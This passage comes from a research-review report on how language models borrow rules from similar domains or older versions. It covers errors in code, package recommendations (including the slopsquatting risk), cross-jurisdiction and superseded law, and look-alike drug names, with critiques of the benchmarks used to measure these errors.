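The last method also worked on a model with 8 billion parameters, which then scored higher than a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family did with any other method tested on it. The best score in the table is still less than half of the 71% that Qwen 2.5 Coder reached on the same problems in Python.

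Across all the problems, examples reduced syntax errors by 15%, and documentation reduced them by 9%. Fine-tuning and further pre-training reduced them much more. Syntax errors then made up fewer than 20% of the remaining failures, so most of the programs that still failed would have passed the compiler's grammar check. Adding the instruction weights didn't always reduce syntax errors further. In MoonBit, the 8-billion-parameter model's syntax errors more than tripled, from 545 to 1,863, even though it solved more problems overall.

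### Code that runs and gives a wrong result

In Lua, a model might write the shop's stock check like this:

```
if count then print("in stock") else print("sold out") end
```

When `count` is 0, this prints "in stock". Lua treats every value as true except `false` and `nil` (no value), so zero counts as true. In Python, zero counts as false, so the equivalent code would print "sold out". The correct Lua is `if count > 0 then`. The faulty version produces no error and gives the right answer for every item in stock, so a test will catch the mistake only if it includes an item with a count of zero.

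Nobody has a good estimate of how often models make silent errors of this kind. On the hardest Lua problems, the four models that Giagnorio and colleagues tested failed between 31% and 45% of the time, and few of those failures were syntax errors. Some of the rest may have come from applying Python's rules to Lua, but others were surely ordinary mistakes in solving the problem. Moumoula and colleagues found lines that mixed the syntax of two languages, but had no tool to measure how common they were.

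Ordinary benchmarks are also poorly suited to finding silent errors. To compare languages fairly, researchers need problems that make sense in all of them. Giagnorio and colleagues removed 33 of the 560 easier problems because they depended too much on Python, and also removed hard problems tied to a single language. A benchmark built this way is likely to contain few problems that test the differences between languages, so a model could do well on it and still treat zero as false in Lua.

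### Older versions as neighbours

A programming language is often most similar to an earlier version of itself. One example is Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Its users wrote more than half a million lines of mathematics in Lean 3, but that code is mostly incompatible with Lean 4, which had its first stable release in September 2023. In Lean 3, a proof usually sits between `begin` and `end`, with commas between the steps, while Lean 4 uses `by` and line breaks.

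*Challenges and Paths* shows o3-mini using Lean 3 syntax when asked for a Lean 4 proof, even though the prompt named Lean 4 more than once. The paper suggests this happened because models had seen much more Lean 3 code. That was a reasonable guess about a model from early 2025, but the amount of Lean 4 code has grown since, so this error is probably much rarer now.

The same work includes a Lean error of a different kind. A model needed a theorem about prime numbers and called it `infinitelyManyPrimes_arithmeticSequence`, but its real name is `forall_exists_prime_gt_and_eq_mod`. The model knew which result it needed but got the name wrong. Unless an earlier version of Lean used that name, the model made it up, so the error isn't interference.

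The same code can also run without an error in two versions of a language but give different results. In Python 2, `5 / 2` gives 2 because dividing one whole number by another discards the remainder, while in Python 3 it gives 2.5. Python 3 is now far more common, so a model maintaining an old Python 2 program may assume the Python 3 rule and write code that calculates an average incorrectly.

Libraries, collections of ready-made code that programs rely on, change more often than languages do. *Challenges and Paths* describes a user who asked Claude 3.7 about an error in a website built with Next.js. The site used a newer way of moving between pages, which required importing a function from `next/navigation`. Claude tried several fixes without noticing that the code still imported it from the older `next/router`. The user may not have mentioned the version, but the project's files showed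 it.

Out-of-date code can still work. Models tend to write `typing.List[int]` in Python, although `list[int]` has been enough since version 3.9, and both forms work. More seriously, models have kept using older, insecure ways of generating random numbers in Java when newer versions offer safer ones. Such a program can pass every functional test and still be easier to attack.

*GitChameleon* (2024) tests whether models can write code for a specified version of a Python library. Its 116 problems are based on real changes between versions, and each answer is checked by running tests. *Challenges and Paths* reports that models had difficulty with such changes even in single functions. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) extends the test to 328 problems and 26 libraries. Most of the versions date from 2021 to 2023, so most of the tested models had them in their training data. Wrong answers are therefore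 less likely to occur because a model never saw the right version, and the test separates interference from ignorance better than a test in Gleam can.

The most common changes in *GitChameleon 2.0* are to arguments or attributes, and a mistake about one of these often stops the program with an error. Changes in what a function does are the rarest, and they are more likely to cause silent errors. A failed test doesn't show that the model was following another version's rules. Running the failed code with other versions of the library would help show whether it was, because code that works with a different version probably follows that version's rules.

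### Packages from another language

Programmers download libraries as packages from public collections, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation fails and the programmer notices. But anyone can publish a package, so an attacker can publish malicious code under the missing name. The installation then succeeds, so the programmer sees no error and may not notice the malicious code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

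In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. Of the 2.23 million packages that the models recommended, 19.7% did not exist in the collection for that language. Of the 76,489 different Python package names that the models invented, 6,705, just under 9%, were real JavaScript packages. Another 663 matched packages for other languages, including 293 for R and 181 for Rust.

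Some of the JavaScript matches must be coincidences, so the figure is weaker evidence of interference than it looks. npm held 5.1 million packages at the time, about nine times as many as PyPI, so a plausible made-up name had a fair chance of already being in use there. A fair comparison would need an estimate of how many names would match by chance. The 293 matches with R are fewer, but R's collection is far smaller than npm's, so they may be stronger evidence of borrowing. More than 90% of the invented Python names matched nothing in the other languages.

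Spracklen and colleagues found that only 133 of the invented names belonged to packages that PyPI had removed, so deleted packages explain almost none of these errors. Old versions of a library can still mislead a model about how to use it.

Studies don't always separate package names that exist nowhere from those that exist only for another language. *PackMonitor* (2026), which proposes a way to stop models from recommending hallucinated packages, counts both kinds as hallucinations. The result is the same for a programmer trying to install the package, but only names from another language are possible evidence of interference.

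More recent models invent fewer package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The best models in the earlier study had similar rates, but its open models averaged 21.7%, while the one open model Churilov tested, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%. The comparison is approximate because Churilov took package names from the code, while Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models to list the packages they needed. Churilov did not count how many of the invented names were real packages for another language, so it's unclear whether that kind of error has also become rarer.

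All five models invented 104 of the same names. Churilov suggests that some of these come from extending a naming pattern too far. Many JavaScript packages have names that begin with an @ sign and an organization's name, and programmers install them under the name they use in their code. `@ember/service` looks like one of these and is correct in code, but programmers can't install it separately because it comes as part of a larger package. The models applied a rule that works for most such names to an exception.

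Attackers could already use some invented names. At least 23 of the packages the models suggested had previously contained malware, which PyPI or npm had since removed. Of 2,282 names that did not exist when the models produced them, 25 had been registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

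## Borrowed rules in law

*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the case of a 16-year-old who buys a website membership to show that the same facts can have different legal results. In China, the contract may depend on whether the teenager's guardian ratifies it. In Germany, it may need the approval of the teenager's legal representative, before or after the purchase. In California, it may be voidable, meaning it stands unless the teenager cancels it.

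If the parents never hear about the purchase and the teenager is happy with it, the contract stands in California but may have no force in China or Germany. A model that applied California's rule to a German sale would mislead the seller. China's rule is so like Germany's that a model that borrowed it for the same sale would probably be right, and its answer wouldn't be an interference error.

A compiler can reject code that uses another language's rules, but legal advice has no such check, so a rule from the wrong jurisdiction may go unnoticed until there is a dispute. Most of the questions in this section state which law applies. Wang and Suresh left that out of their questions to find out which country a model assumes.

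### The same words for different rules

Until the end of 2024, a German tenant who objected to the termination of a lease had to do so in written form. In German law this means a document with a handwritten signature, so an email didn't count. But in California, an electronic record generally satisfies a law that requires writing if the parties have agreed to deal with each other electronically. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses the German rule in one of its test questions.

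If an English-speaking tenant in Berlin had asked a chatbot in 2024 whether an email would count as objecting "in writing", a yes would have followed the Californian meaning of the phrase, and she could have lost the apartment. Translation makes this mistake more likely because German has separate terms for a signed document and for readable text such as an email, and an English speaker might call both "writing". The question pairs a familiar cue with the need for an unfamiliar answer, which was the most harmful combination in Osgood's account of human learning.

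Article numbers can mislead in the same way. In Vietnam's 2012 Labor Code, Article 111 covered annual leave. In the 2019 code that replaced it, Article 111 covers weekly breaks, and annual leave has moved to Article 113. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) compares the two codes and finds that for 155 of the 178 article numbers they share, the texts have little wording in common. It also finds thousands of old legal answers whose citations now lead to a different rule or to none.

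A word can even have two meanings within one legal system. A test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, included a question about remedies in California when "a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The sponsor was a financial firm and the broker sold securities, but some of the AI products treated the question as one about real estate, where brokers are more familiar to most people. The products scored between 3% and 80% on the question, while the lawyers who answered it scored 100%.

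### Matching conclusions to legal systems

Yang and colleagues built CrossLex to test whether models keep the laws of China, California and Germany apart. They chose 55 issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labor law that arise in all three places. For each issue, they recorded the three rules and their legal sources, then varied the facts to make seven cases, for a total of 385. They described the facts without wording that would reveal a country. A language model turned the cases into questions, and 6,149 questions passed the checks described below.

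There are three kinds of question:

- **Single-jurisdiction questions** name one jurisdiction and ask for the right conclusion under its law.
- **Combination questions** offer several sets of three conclusions, one for each jurisdiction, and the model has to pick the set that is right throughout.
- **Matching questions** give a pool of conclusions, and the model has to assign the right one to each jurisdiction.

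The wrong options include rules taken from another jurisdiction, conclusions that reverse the right one, and rules stated too broadly. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Single jurisdiction | Combination | Matching: all three right | China right | California right | Germany right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 91.8 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
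| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 | 79.5 | 89.9 | 94.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 | 78.0 | 88.1 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 47.6 | 46.6 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 45.3 | 42.4 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.8 | 86.6 | 30.4 | 39.4 | 45.5 | 47.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 42.4 | 77.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 | 89.2 | 12.1 | 37.9 | 41.2 | 34.3 |

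Yang and colleagues conclude that models can find plausible legal conclusions but often fail to connect each one with the right jurisdiction. The scores don't support this reading well. It implies that GPT-5.6 has learned all three laws almost perfectly but mixes them up more than half the time when it handles them together, which would be strong evidence of interference.

The near-perfect scores on single-jurisdiction questions are partly due to how Yang and colleagues chose the questions. They had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro answer every candidate question, and kept only those where all three agreed on the answer and cited suitable law. Two legally trained reviewers then checked each remaining question. The agreement rule removes questions that are hard for such models, so GPT-5.6's score of 99.6% is weak evidence of how it would do on legal questions in general.

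The low matching scores are puzzling because the same rule applied to matching questions too. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 had agreed on the answers, yet their successors GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got only 30% to 44% of the questions right. All three families are unlikely to have become so much worse at Chinese, Californian and German law in a single update. Llama 3.3 70B, a much weaker model from 2024, picked the right conclusion for California 77.8% of the time, compared with only 46.6% for GPT-5.6.

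GPT-5.6's errors also cluster. If a mistake about one jurisdiction had no connection with mistakes about the others, it would match all three correctly in

0.476 × 0.466 × 0.507 ≈ 11%

of cases. It actually did so in 43.7%, close to its score for California alone, which is the most it could have achieved. In other words, it usually got everything right or nearly everything wrong.

The average number of wrong matches in each failed answer shows this more clearly. It is the sum of the three error rates divided by the share of questions on which the model made any error. For GPT-5.6 this gives

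(52.4 + 53.4 + 49.3) / 56.3 ≈ 2.8

wrong matches out of three, assuming that all the percentages cover the same questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro also averages 2.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 2.4, while Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 average between 1.3 and 1.4.

A model that applied California's rule to Germany would get one match wrong, and one that swapped the Chinese and German rules would get two wrong. A model would probably get all three wrong if it misunderstood the answer format, ran out of room before answering, or gave a correct answer that the scoring software couldn't read. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports that a scoring fault in an earlier version of its test marked answers with accented letters as wrong, which lowered some Czech scores by up to 90 percentage points. There is no proof that CrossLex has a similar fault, but GPT-5.6's 43.7% is weak evidence that the model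 confuses legal systems.

The combination questions, by contrast, may be too easy. Qwen3-8B got 94.8% of single-jurisdiction questions right for China, 89.6% for California and 57.1% for Germany. If its errors were independent, it would get all three conclusions right about 49% of the time, but it chose the right combination 89.2% of the time. Some of the difference could come from ruling out a set after spotting one wrong conclusion in it. The options may also give the answer away, as Ovcharov found in earlier work on multiple-choice law exams. Mixing up jurisdictions is therefore only one possible reason for the drop from combination to matching questions, because the matching format is also harder.

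When Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 made errors, they usually got one match wrong and the other two right. All three did worst on China, although Qwen3.7-Max had correctly answered all the single-jurisdiction questions about China. Perhaps they chose German conclusions that resembled the Chinese ones. The two countries' rules on teenagers' contracts, for example, are similar. Some wrong options come from another jurisdiction's law, so Yang and colleagues could calculate an interference share by counting how often models chose those options, but they don't report that count.

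### Citing the right law

CrossLex also tests whether models cite the law behind their answers. Let *P* be the share of a model's citations that are on the approved list for the question, and *R* the share of the list that the model cites. The citation score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the list contains two statutes and the model cites one of them plus two that aren't on the list, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. Yang and colleagues then score a wrong answer as zero and a right answer as its F1. The model's "Grounded Joint" score is the average over all questions.

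On single-jurisdiction questions, GPT-5.6 answered 99.6% correctly but had a combined score of 59.8%. GLM-5.2 had the best combined score, 66.6%. On matching questions, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 45.2%, and GPT-5.6 scored 16.0%. These low scores are a serious problem for a lawyer who needs to check an answer. But a model loses points whether it cites another country's statute, the wrong statute from the right country, or a suitable authority missing from the list, so the score doesn't measure borrowing.

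One of the two remedies Yang and colleagues tried was retrieval, which means finding relevant documents and giving them to the model with the question. Their system identified the jurisdiction and searched its law for passages that shared words with the question. This helped some models choose the right answer but improved the combined score only a little. Evidently, models given the right text didn't always cite it for the right conclusion.

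The other remedy was to fine-tune small models on CrossLex questions. This greatly improved their citations while keeping their answers accurate, and some matched or beat much larger commercial models. However, Yang and colleagues separated the training and test questions by case, not by legal issue. Each issue had seven cases, so a model could learn which statutes to cite for teenagers' contracts and then be tested on another teenager's contract. The improvement may therefore come from memorizing citations for 55 issues. Testing the models on issues left out of training would show whether they had learned to distinguish between legal systems.

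### Errors that may only be ignorance

Studies of a single country's law often find many errors without showing where they come from. Dahl and colleagues (2024) found that chatbots gave false legal information more than half the time on a range of tasks. Magesh and colleagues (2025) found error rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools that look up documents before answering. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) summarizes both results, which concern older systems and mostly American law. Models have probably read more about American law than about any other, so there is no obvious, more familiar legal system for them to borrow rules from. Many of the errors were inventions, such as nonexistent court cases.

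Comparing error rates across countries isn't enough to show whether a model is borrowing another country's rules. *Place Matters* (2025), for example, compares error rates for Los Angeles, London and Sydney, but a model could do worse in Sydney either because it applies English rules there or because it knows little Australian law.

Taiwan looks like a good place to find borrowed rules, since it shares a language with mainland China but has its own legal system, shaped by German and Japanese law. In *TW-LegalBench*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the facts of 535 Taiwanese criminal cases and asked which statutes applied. Between 70.2% and 89.8% of the models' citations were to real provisions that didn't apply to the case, and another 9.9% to 28.3% were to provisions that didn't exist. The most accurate model, a small one trained on Taiwanese text, was right 9.9% of the time.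 Chen and colleagues compared citations down to the paragraph and smaller subdivisions, so the low scores may partly reflect a strict standard.

When a model cites a real provision that doesn't apply, it may have borrowed the article number from another jurisdiction. Theft is Article 264 of mainland China's Criminal Law but Article 320 of Taiwan's Criminal Code. Taiwan's code also has an Article 264, about a different crime, so a model that borrowed the mainland number would cite a real Taiwanese provision that didn't apply. But a model that guessed a number at random could do the same. Chen and colleagues don't check whether the wrong citations would be right on the mainland, so their results show poor knowledge of Taiwanese statutes but not its cause.

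Even when most models give the same wrong answer, it can be unclear whether they borrowed another country's rule. In one of Chen and colleagues' exam questions, a widowed father gave one son NT$1.5 million to study abroad and the other the same amount to open a shop. He then died, leaving NT$3 million. Under Taiwanese law, only the gift for the shop counts as an advance on the inheritance, so the total to divide is NT$4.5 million, and the son who studied abroad receives NT$2.25 million. All 13 models got this wrong, and 11 answered NT$1.5 million. That answer would be right in a country that ignores gifts made during a parent's lifetime, but a model could also reach it by halving the remaining money, without any knowledge of inheritance law.

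A translation experiment offers a hint of both kinds of transfer. Chen and colleagues translated the 2024 exam questions into English and into the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland, then gave them to GPT-4o. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, but its accuracy on individual subjects shifted. In English, it did better on the property-declaration law for public servants, which Taiwan modeled largely on American ethics laws, and worse on subjects with many local numerical limits, such as taxes, labor disputes and border control.

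This pattern would fit if English wording made the models more likely to use American rules, which would help where Taiwan had copied those rules and hurt where it had set its own numbers. Chen and colleagues suggest a simpler reason for the improvement: the terms in the copied law have exact English equivalents. The drop could also come from translation problems, and nobody checked whether the wrong numbers were American ones. The simplified Chinese version is harder to interpret because the translating model often replaced formal legal terms with everyday words.

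*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) looked directly for borrowed citations and found none. Alrajeh asked three models which article covered a given subject in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and in Saudi Arabia's newer and less widely discussed data-protection law. The models found the right GDPR article 94% to 100% of the time, but the right Saudi article only 7% to 40%. Asking in Arabic instead of English made little difference.

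The GDPR would be an obvious source of borrowed rules for a model answering questions about the Saudi law. Alrajeh included questions about rights that the GDPR grants and the Saudi law doesn't, such as moving one's data to another company (Article 20 of the GDPR). The Saudi law has 43 articles, so a model could easily have cited its Article 20 by mistake. No model used the GDPR's article number in 15 answers to such questions. On questions that the Saudi law does answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the correct one. These citations seem to be guesses based on a rough idea of the law's layout, which points to weak knowledge of the law.

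Fifteen answers are too few to rule out occasional borrowing, and the test only covers article numbers. A model that cited any Saudi article for the right to move one's data would be accepting a right that exists in the GDPR but not in the Saudi law. It might have borrowed the right from the GDPR and made up the number, or it might have followed the question's false premise that such an article existed.

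Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), the report with the question about the unlicensed broker, gives some evidence that applying the law of more than one jurisdiction is difficult. It compared ChatGPT, three specialized legal products and a group of lawyers on about 200 questions about American law. Scores were 14 points lower on average on the fourteen questions that required the law of more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's score didn't fall.

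One product timed out without answering a question that required participants to survey all 50 states. With only 14 questions, a zero on one lowers an average of about 78% by between five and six points. Another product relied on an incomplete summary, which was a research failure, not a confusion of one state's rule with another's. The instructions also told participants which jurisdictions to search. When one question named the wrong jurisdiction, three of the four AI products identified the error and answered under the right law.

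### Old and new versions of a law

A country's present law is often most similar to its earlier law, just as Lean 4 is most similar to Lean 3. The old text covers the same subject, shares much of the wording and sometimes has years of commentary. It may also still apply, because courts generally judge events by the law in force at the time.

Few tests measure whether a model uses the right version of a statute. *NitiBench+* (2026) examines 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Of these, 44 cite statutes in their reference answers, but only nine record which version they rely on, and none grades a model on its choice of version. A few other recent studies do examine this choice and contain the best evidence of borrowing in law.

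Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested in *LawShift* whether models that predict court judgments respond when a statute changes. They covered 31 kinds of revision, such as widening an offense, removing a condition or changing the length of a sentence. Real judgments under a new statute are often scarce, so the researchers worked out how each revision should affect the outcome and compared the models' predictions before and after the change.

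Han and colleagues tested five models, which were reliable when the outcome should have stayed the same and struggled when it should have changed. A model that kept applying the old statute would produce this pattern, because the old rule gives the right answer whenever the revision makes no difference to the outcome. The pass rates alone don't prove that the models did this, since a model can also fail by predicting something that is wrong under both versions. The language models adapted better only when the revision altered the sentence, and all the models did better when a change was stated explicitly than when it was rephrased.

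*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI on 60 Indian contract-law cases. On long-established topics such as offer and acceptance, the models got 80% to 100% right. On ten cases involving 2018 amendments and related developments, ChatGPT got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. The errors tended to follow the reasoning that courts used before the amendments, which suggests that the models were borrowing the older rules, though there were only 12 errors.

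A model's training data can't cover a change in the law that came later. Prior and colleagues wrote 115 questions about German laws amended after November 2024 and gave them to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose training data ended earlier. Without access to documents, GPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion 40% of the time but fully applied the right version of the law in only 14% of its answers. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the figures were 24% and 5%. Many of the questions call for a yes or no, so some of the right conclusions were probably luck.

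In most of their answers, the models confidently applied the superseded rule. These are interference errors from the old law, but they were almost inevitable because the models didn't know the new one. The instructions allowed the models to say that they didn't have enough information, which Claude did 22 times and GPT-5.1 never did.

The clearest evidence that models borrow a rule even when they know the right one comes from China, whose Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. Suppose a man died in 2019 and his closest relatives were a brother and the daughter of a sister who had died before him. Under the old Succession Law, only the brother inherits, while the Civil Code also gives the niece the share her mother would have received. The old law normally applies because the man died before the Civil Code replaced it, even if the case reaches court in 2023.

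Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 Chinese judgments from 2022 to 2024, half citing the Civil Code and half citing the statutes it replaced. They gave nine models the facts and claims from samples of these cases, without the court's reasoning, and asked which provisions applied. The score is the number of provisions the model cited in the right version, divided by the number that either the model or the court cited. A model therefore loses points if it cites the wrong version, misses a provision or adds one the court did not cite.

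All nine models scored above 70% on cases under the Civil Code and below 25% on cases under the older statutes. Huang and colleagues then sorted the errors in which a model missed a law the court had applied. In 69% to 94% of these errors, depending on the model, the model cited the Civil Code where an older statute applied, and in at most 14% it made the opposite mistake. The two sets of cases were the same size, so a model choosing between versions of the law at random would have made both mistakes about equally often.

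The models could usually tell the versions apart. When Huang and colleagues showed them a provision and asked whether it came from the Civil Code or an older statute, the models were right 88% to 100% of the time. They also correctly answered more than 80% of questions about when each version applies. The tests had only 50 and 16 questions, and recognizing a provision is easier than recalling it. Even so, the gap is too large to come mostly from the models not knowing the old law.

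The models also did better when Huang and colleagues reminded them to consider when the events had happened and whether the new law applied to the past. The reminder supplied no legal knowledge and didn't specify which version of the law to choose. On cases under the older statutes, GPT-5.4's score rose from 24% to 42% at its high reasoning setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from about 14% to 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 1% to only 11% at its highest setting.

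The Civil Code may not fully fit this reference's definition of a neighbor, because the models haven't necessarily read more about it than about the older statutes, which had been in force for many years and produced a great deal of text. The preference for new law in China is also the reverse of what the Indian test found. Prior and colleagues got mixed results when they looked for a similar preference in Germany. They compared questions set before and after October 2014, and the models did clearly better on the later ones only when they searched the web. That comparison shows whether older cases are harder, but not whether the wrong answers follow the newer law.

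## Drugs with look-alike names

Hydroxyzine is an antihistamine that doctors prescribe for itching and anxiety. Hydralazine relaxes blood vessels and lowers blood pressure. Both names have eleven letters, and only the middle three differ.

Knowing what hydralazine does doesn't help with hydroxyzine, whereas much of what a programmer knows about Java carries over to Kotlin. If a model answers that hydroxyzine treats high blood pressure, which is true of hydralazine, it has made an interference error with no positive transfer to offset it.

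Health workers call these look-alike, sound-alike (LASA) names. Some of the similarities are deliberate. The World Health Organization, which approves international generic names, gives related drugs a common stem, such as the "-cillin" in ampicillin. Bryan, Aronson and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Safety in Medication Nomenclature*, studied 7,987 of these generic names to find features that might cause confusion. A guess based on a stem is often right about the type of drug but wrong about some detail of the particular one, which is much closer to what happens in code and law.

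### Mix-ups among people

The best-known list of confusable pairs comes from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American nonprofit. ISMP (2024) compiled it from pairs in its safety newsletters and from lists that it and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drew up. The newsletters rely partly on mistakes that people report to the institute, according to ECRI's *Updated ISMP List of Often Confused Drug Names Now Available*.

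Because the list comes from reported mistakes, it includes pairs that hardly look alike, such as lithium and the painkiller Ultram. It also includes products with the same name. Dramamine, a brand of motion-sickness remedies, has versions with three different active ingredients, including ginger root. An article in The Hospitalist reported about 528 pairs in one edition, but the list gives each pair twice, once under each name, so the number of different pairs may be closer to half that.

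ISMP recommends writing a medicine's purpose on the prescription, using both its brand and generic names, and requiring at least five typed letters before a computer shows matching drugs. Typing "hydr" brings up both hydroxyzine and hydralazine. The fifth letter separates them, but "hydro" still brings up both hydroxyzine and hydrochlorothiazide, which is a blood-pressure drug like hydralazine.

The list also prints the names as hydrOXYzine and hydrALAZINE, with capitals to draw attention to the difference. When Galanter, Bryson and colleagues reviewed the research in *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors during Computerized Entry* (2014), this lettering had produced mixed results in laboratory experiments, and there was no published evidence that it helped in practice.

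Computer menus create risks of their own. In May 2024 a three-week-old baby died after a doctor chose sodium acid phosphate from a drop-down menu instead of sodium chloride, as reported in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Are electronic prescribing systems increasing the risk of ‘look-alike sound-alike’ medication errors?*

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often people confuse drug names. Pharmacy Times' *Look-alike, Soundalike Drugs* (2026) puts the share at 6.2% to 14.7% of all medication errors, while Bryan and colleagues put it at up to 25%. Estimates per prescription differ even more. *Prevention strategies to identify LASA errors* cites studies that link 1% of prescriptions dispensed in the United States to look-alike, sound-alike (LASA) errors. Galanter and colleagues cite a rate of at least 0.1% for wrong-drug errors of every kind.

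The largest counts come from voluntary reports. US Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines, found 26,604 reports from 2003 to 2006 of errors involving 3,170 pairs of look-alike or sound-alike drug names. About 1.4% of the errors may have harmed the patient, and seven may have contributed to a death, according to Relias Media's *Too many look-alike, sound-alike drug names*.

These counts can't give an error rate, because voluntary reports include only some of the mistakes and don't show how many chances there were to make one. If one hospital reports 40 mix-ups in a year and another reports 10, the first may be more careless, may be larger, or may have staff who are more willing to report mistakes. The 1.4% isn't a reliable measure of harm either, because people are more likely to notice a mistake that makes someone ill.

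Prescription records avoid some of these problems because they include mistakes that nobody reported. In *Detection of Potential Look-Alike/Sound-Alike Medication Errors Using Veterans Affairs Administrative Databases*, Zacher, Cunningham and colleagues (2018) searched these records for possible mix-ups in 20 pairs of drugs. But a patient may switch from one drug to another with a similar name for a good medical reason.

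Measuring a model's error rate should be much easier. A tester can ask the model about every pair on the ISMP list and count both its answers and its errors.

### Treating two drugs as one

There is little direct evidence that language models confuse pairs such as hydroxyzine and hydralazine. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *What's in a Name?*, giving ten models the names of drugs that don't exist. They took 655 name parts, mostly endings, from an American Medical Association list and attached them to invented beginnings. For example, "dimicillin" uses the real ending "-cillin", and its control was the wholly invented word "dimiglimto".

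In one task, the models had to identify the drug by choosing the type that its name's ending implied, one of two unrelated types, or "non-existent drug". In the other, they answered a patient's question, such as whether the drug worked for a certain condition. Consistently, more models treated the drug as real when its name had a real ending than when the name was nonsense. The larger models were more likely than the small ones to choose the type that the ending implied. Two small models specialized for medicine did worst at answering patients' questions. One of them, Meditron3, accepted almost any string of letters as a drug.

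Guessing a drug's class from the ending of its name can be reasonable, since new drugs appear every year. A pharmacist who came across dimicillin would probably also take it for a penicillin, but would say that this was a guess. The models usually didn't, perhaps because a familiar-looking name makes them less likely to answer "I don't know". Mo and colleagues checked three models for signs of doubt in the answers that accepted a made-up name. The share of these answers that expressed no doubt ranged from 66% to at least 98%, depending on the model and the kind of name. Gemini 3 Flash expressed doubt in 1.8% of its answers about invented drugs with real endings and in 5.0% of its answers about real drugs.

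A model can also accept a false drug name that lacks a familiar ending. In Henry, Smith and colleagues' *Drug or Pokémon?* (2026), models mistook the names of Pokémon characters in medication lists for real drugs, perhaps because everything else on the list was a drug.

When models described invented drugs, they often used facts about real ones. Mo and colleagues examined 70 such answers. In 22, every claim could apply to some real drug, and another 33 mixed such claims with invented ones. This pattern resembles interference, but the counts don't show what share of the answers interference caused, because a claim counted if it matched any real drug, whether or not the names were similar. A statement such as "it treats bacterial infections" matches dozens.

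Mo and colleagues also tested how much models rely on the endings of 653 real names. They replaced the beginning of each name, the ending, or both, and measured how likely the model was to give the right answer. Their score for the ending is

A = (p₁ − p₀) / (p − p₀),

where p is the probability of the right answer for the real name, p₁ the probability when only the ending is real, and p₀ the probability when the whole name is nonsense. Suppose these are 90%, 70% and 10%. The score is then 60/80, or 0.75, so the ending alone accounts for three-quarters of the difference between the real name and nonsense.

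On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5 7B relied mainly on the ending for 206 of the 653 drugs and on the full name for 157. When asked whether a drug suited a condition, it relied mainly on the ending for 110 and on the full name for 187. For most of the other drugs, its results did not differ reliably from those for nonsense. The ending is often enough to identify a drug's type, but not to know what that particular drug treats.

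Because OLMo 3 7B's training data is public, Mo and colleagues could count how often each drug name appeared in it. On the multiple-choice questions, the model relied more on a name's ending when the name was rarer. The correlation was only −0.21, but it fits the idea that models fall back on general patterns when they know little about a particular case.

OLMo also made what looks like a true interference error. When asked whether antazoline works for allergic conjunctivitis, an eye allergy, it said that this was not a standard treatment and described a drug that narrows blood vessels. That description fits naphazoline, while antazoline is an antihistamine for this kind of allergy. The similar names may not be the only cause, because manufacturers have sold the two drugs in the same eye drops, and the model's training data may have mentioned them together. The ending "-azoline" also doesn't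 identify the type of drug, since both antihistamines and drugs that narrow blood vessels can have it.

In another answer, OLMo credited seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug, with trial results from other drugs ending in "-ciclib". It also gave seliciclib the code name ABT-199, which belongs to venetoclax, a leukemia drug with a dissimilar name. Mo and colleagues chose these answers from a small model as illustrations, so the answers don't show how often leading models make such errors.

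Checking endings might even help a model tell hydroxyzine from hydralazine, because only hydralazine has "-dralazine", the official stem for its type of drug. But endings would mislead a model about nystatin, an antifungal whose name ends like those of the cholesterol-lowering statins. The name of the antipsychotic aripiprazole likewise ends like that of omeprazole, a drug for stomach acid. ISMP lists nystatin as confused with the statins, and aripiprazole as confused with the whole group of acid-reducing drugs that includes omeprazole. Both would be good test questions because a model that relied on the ending would give a predictable wrong answer.

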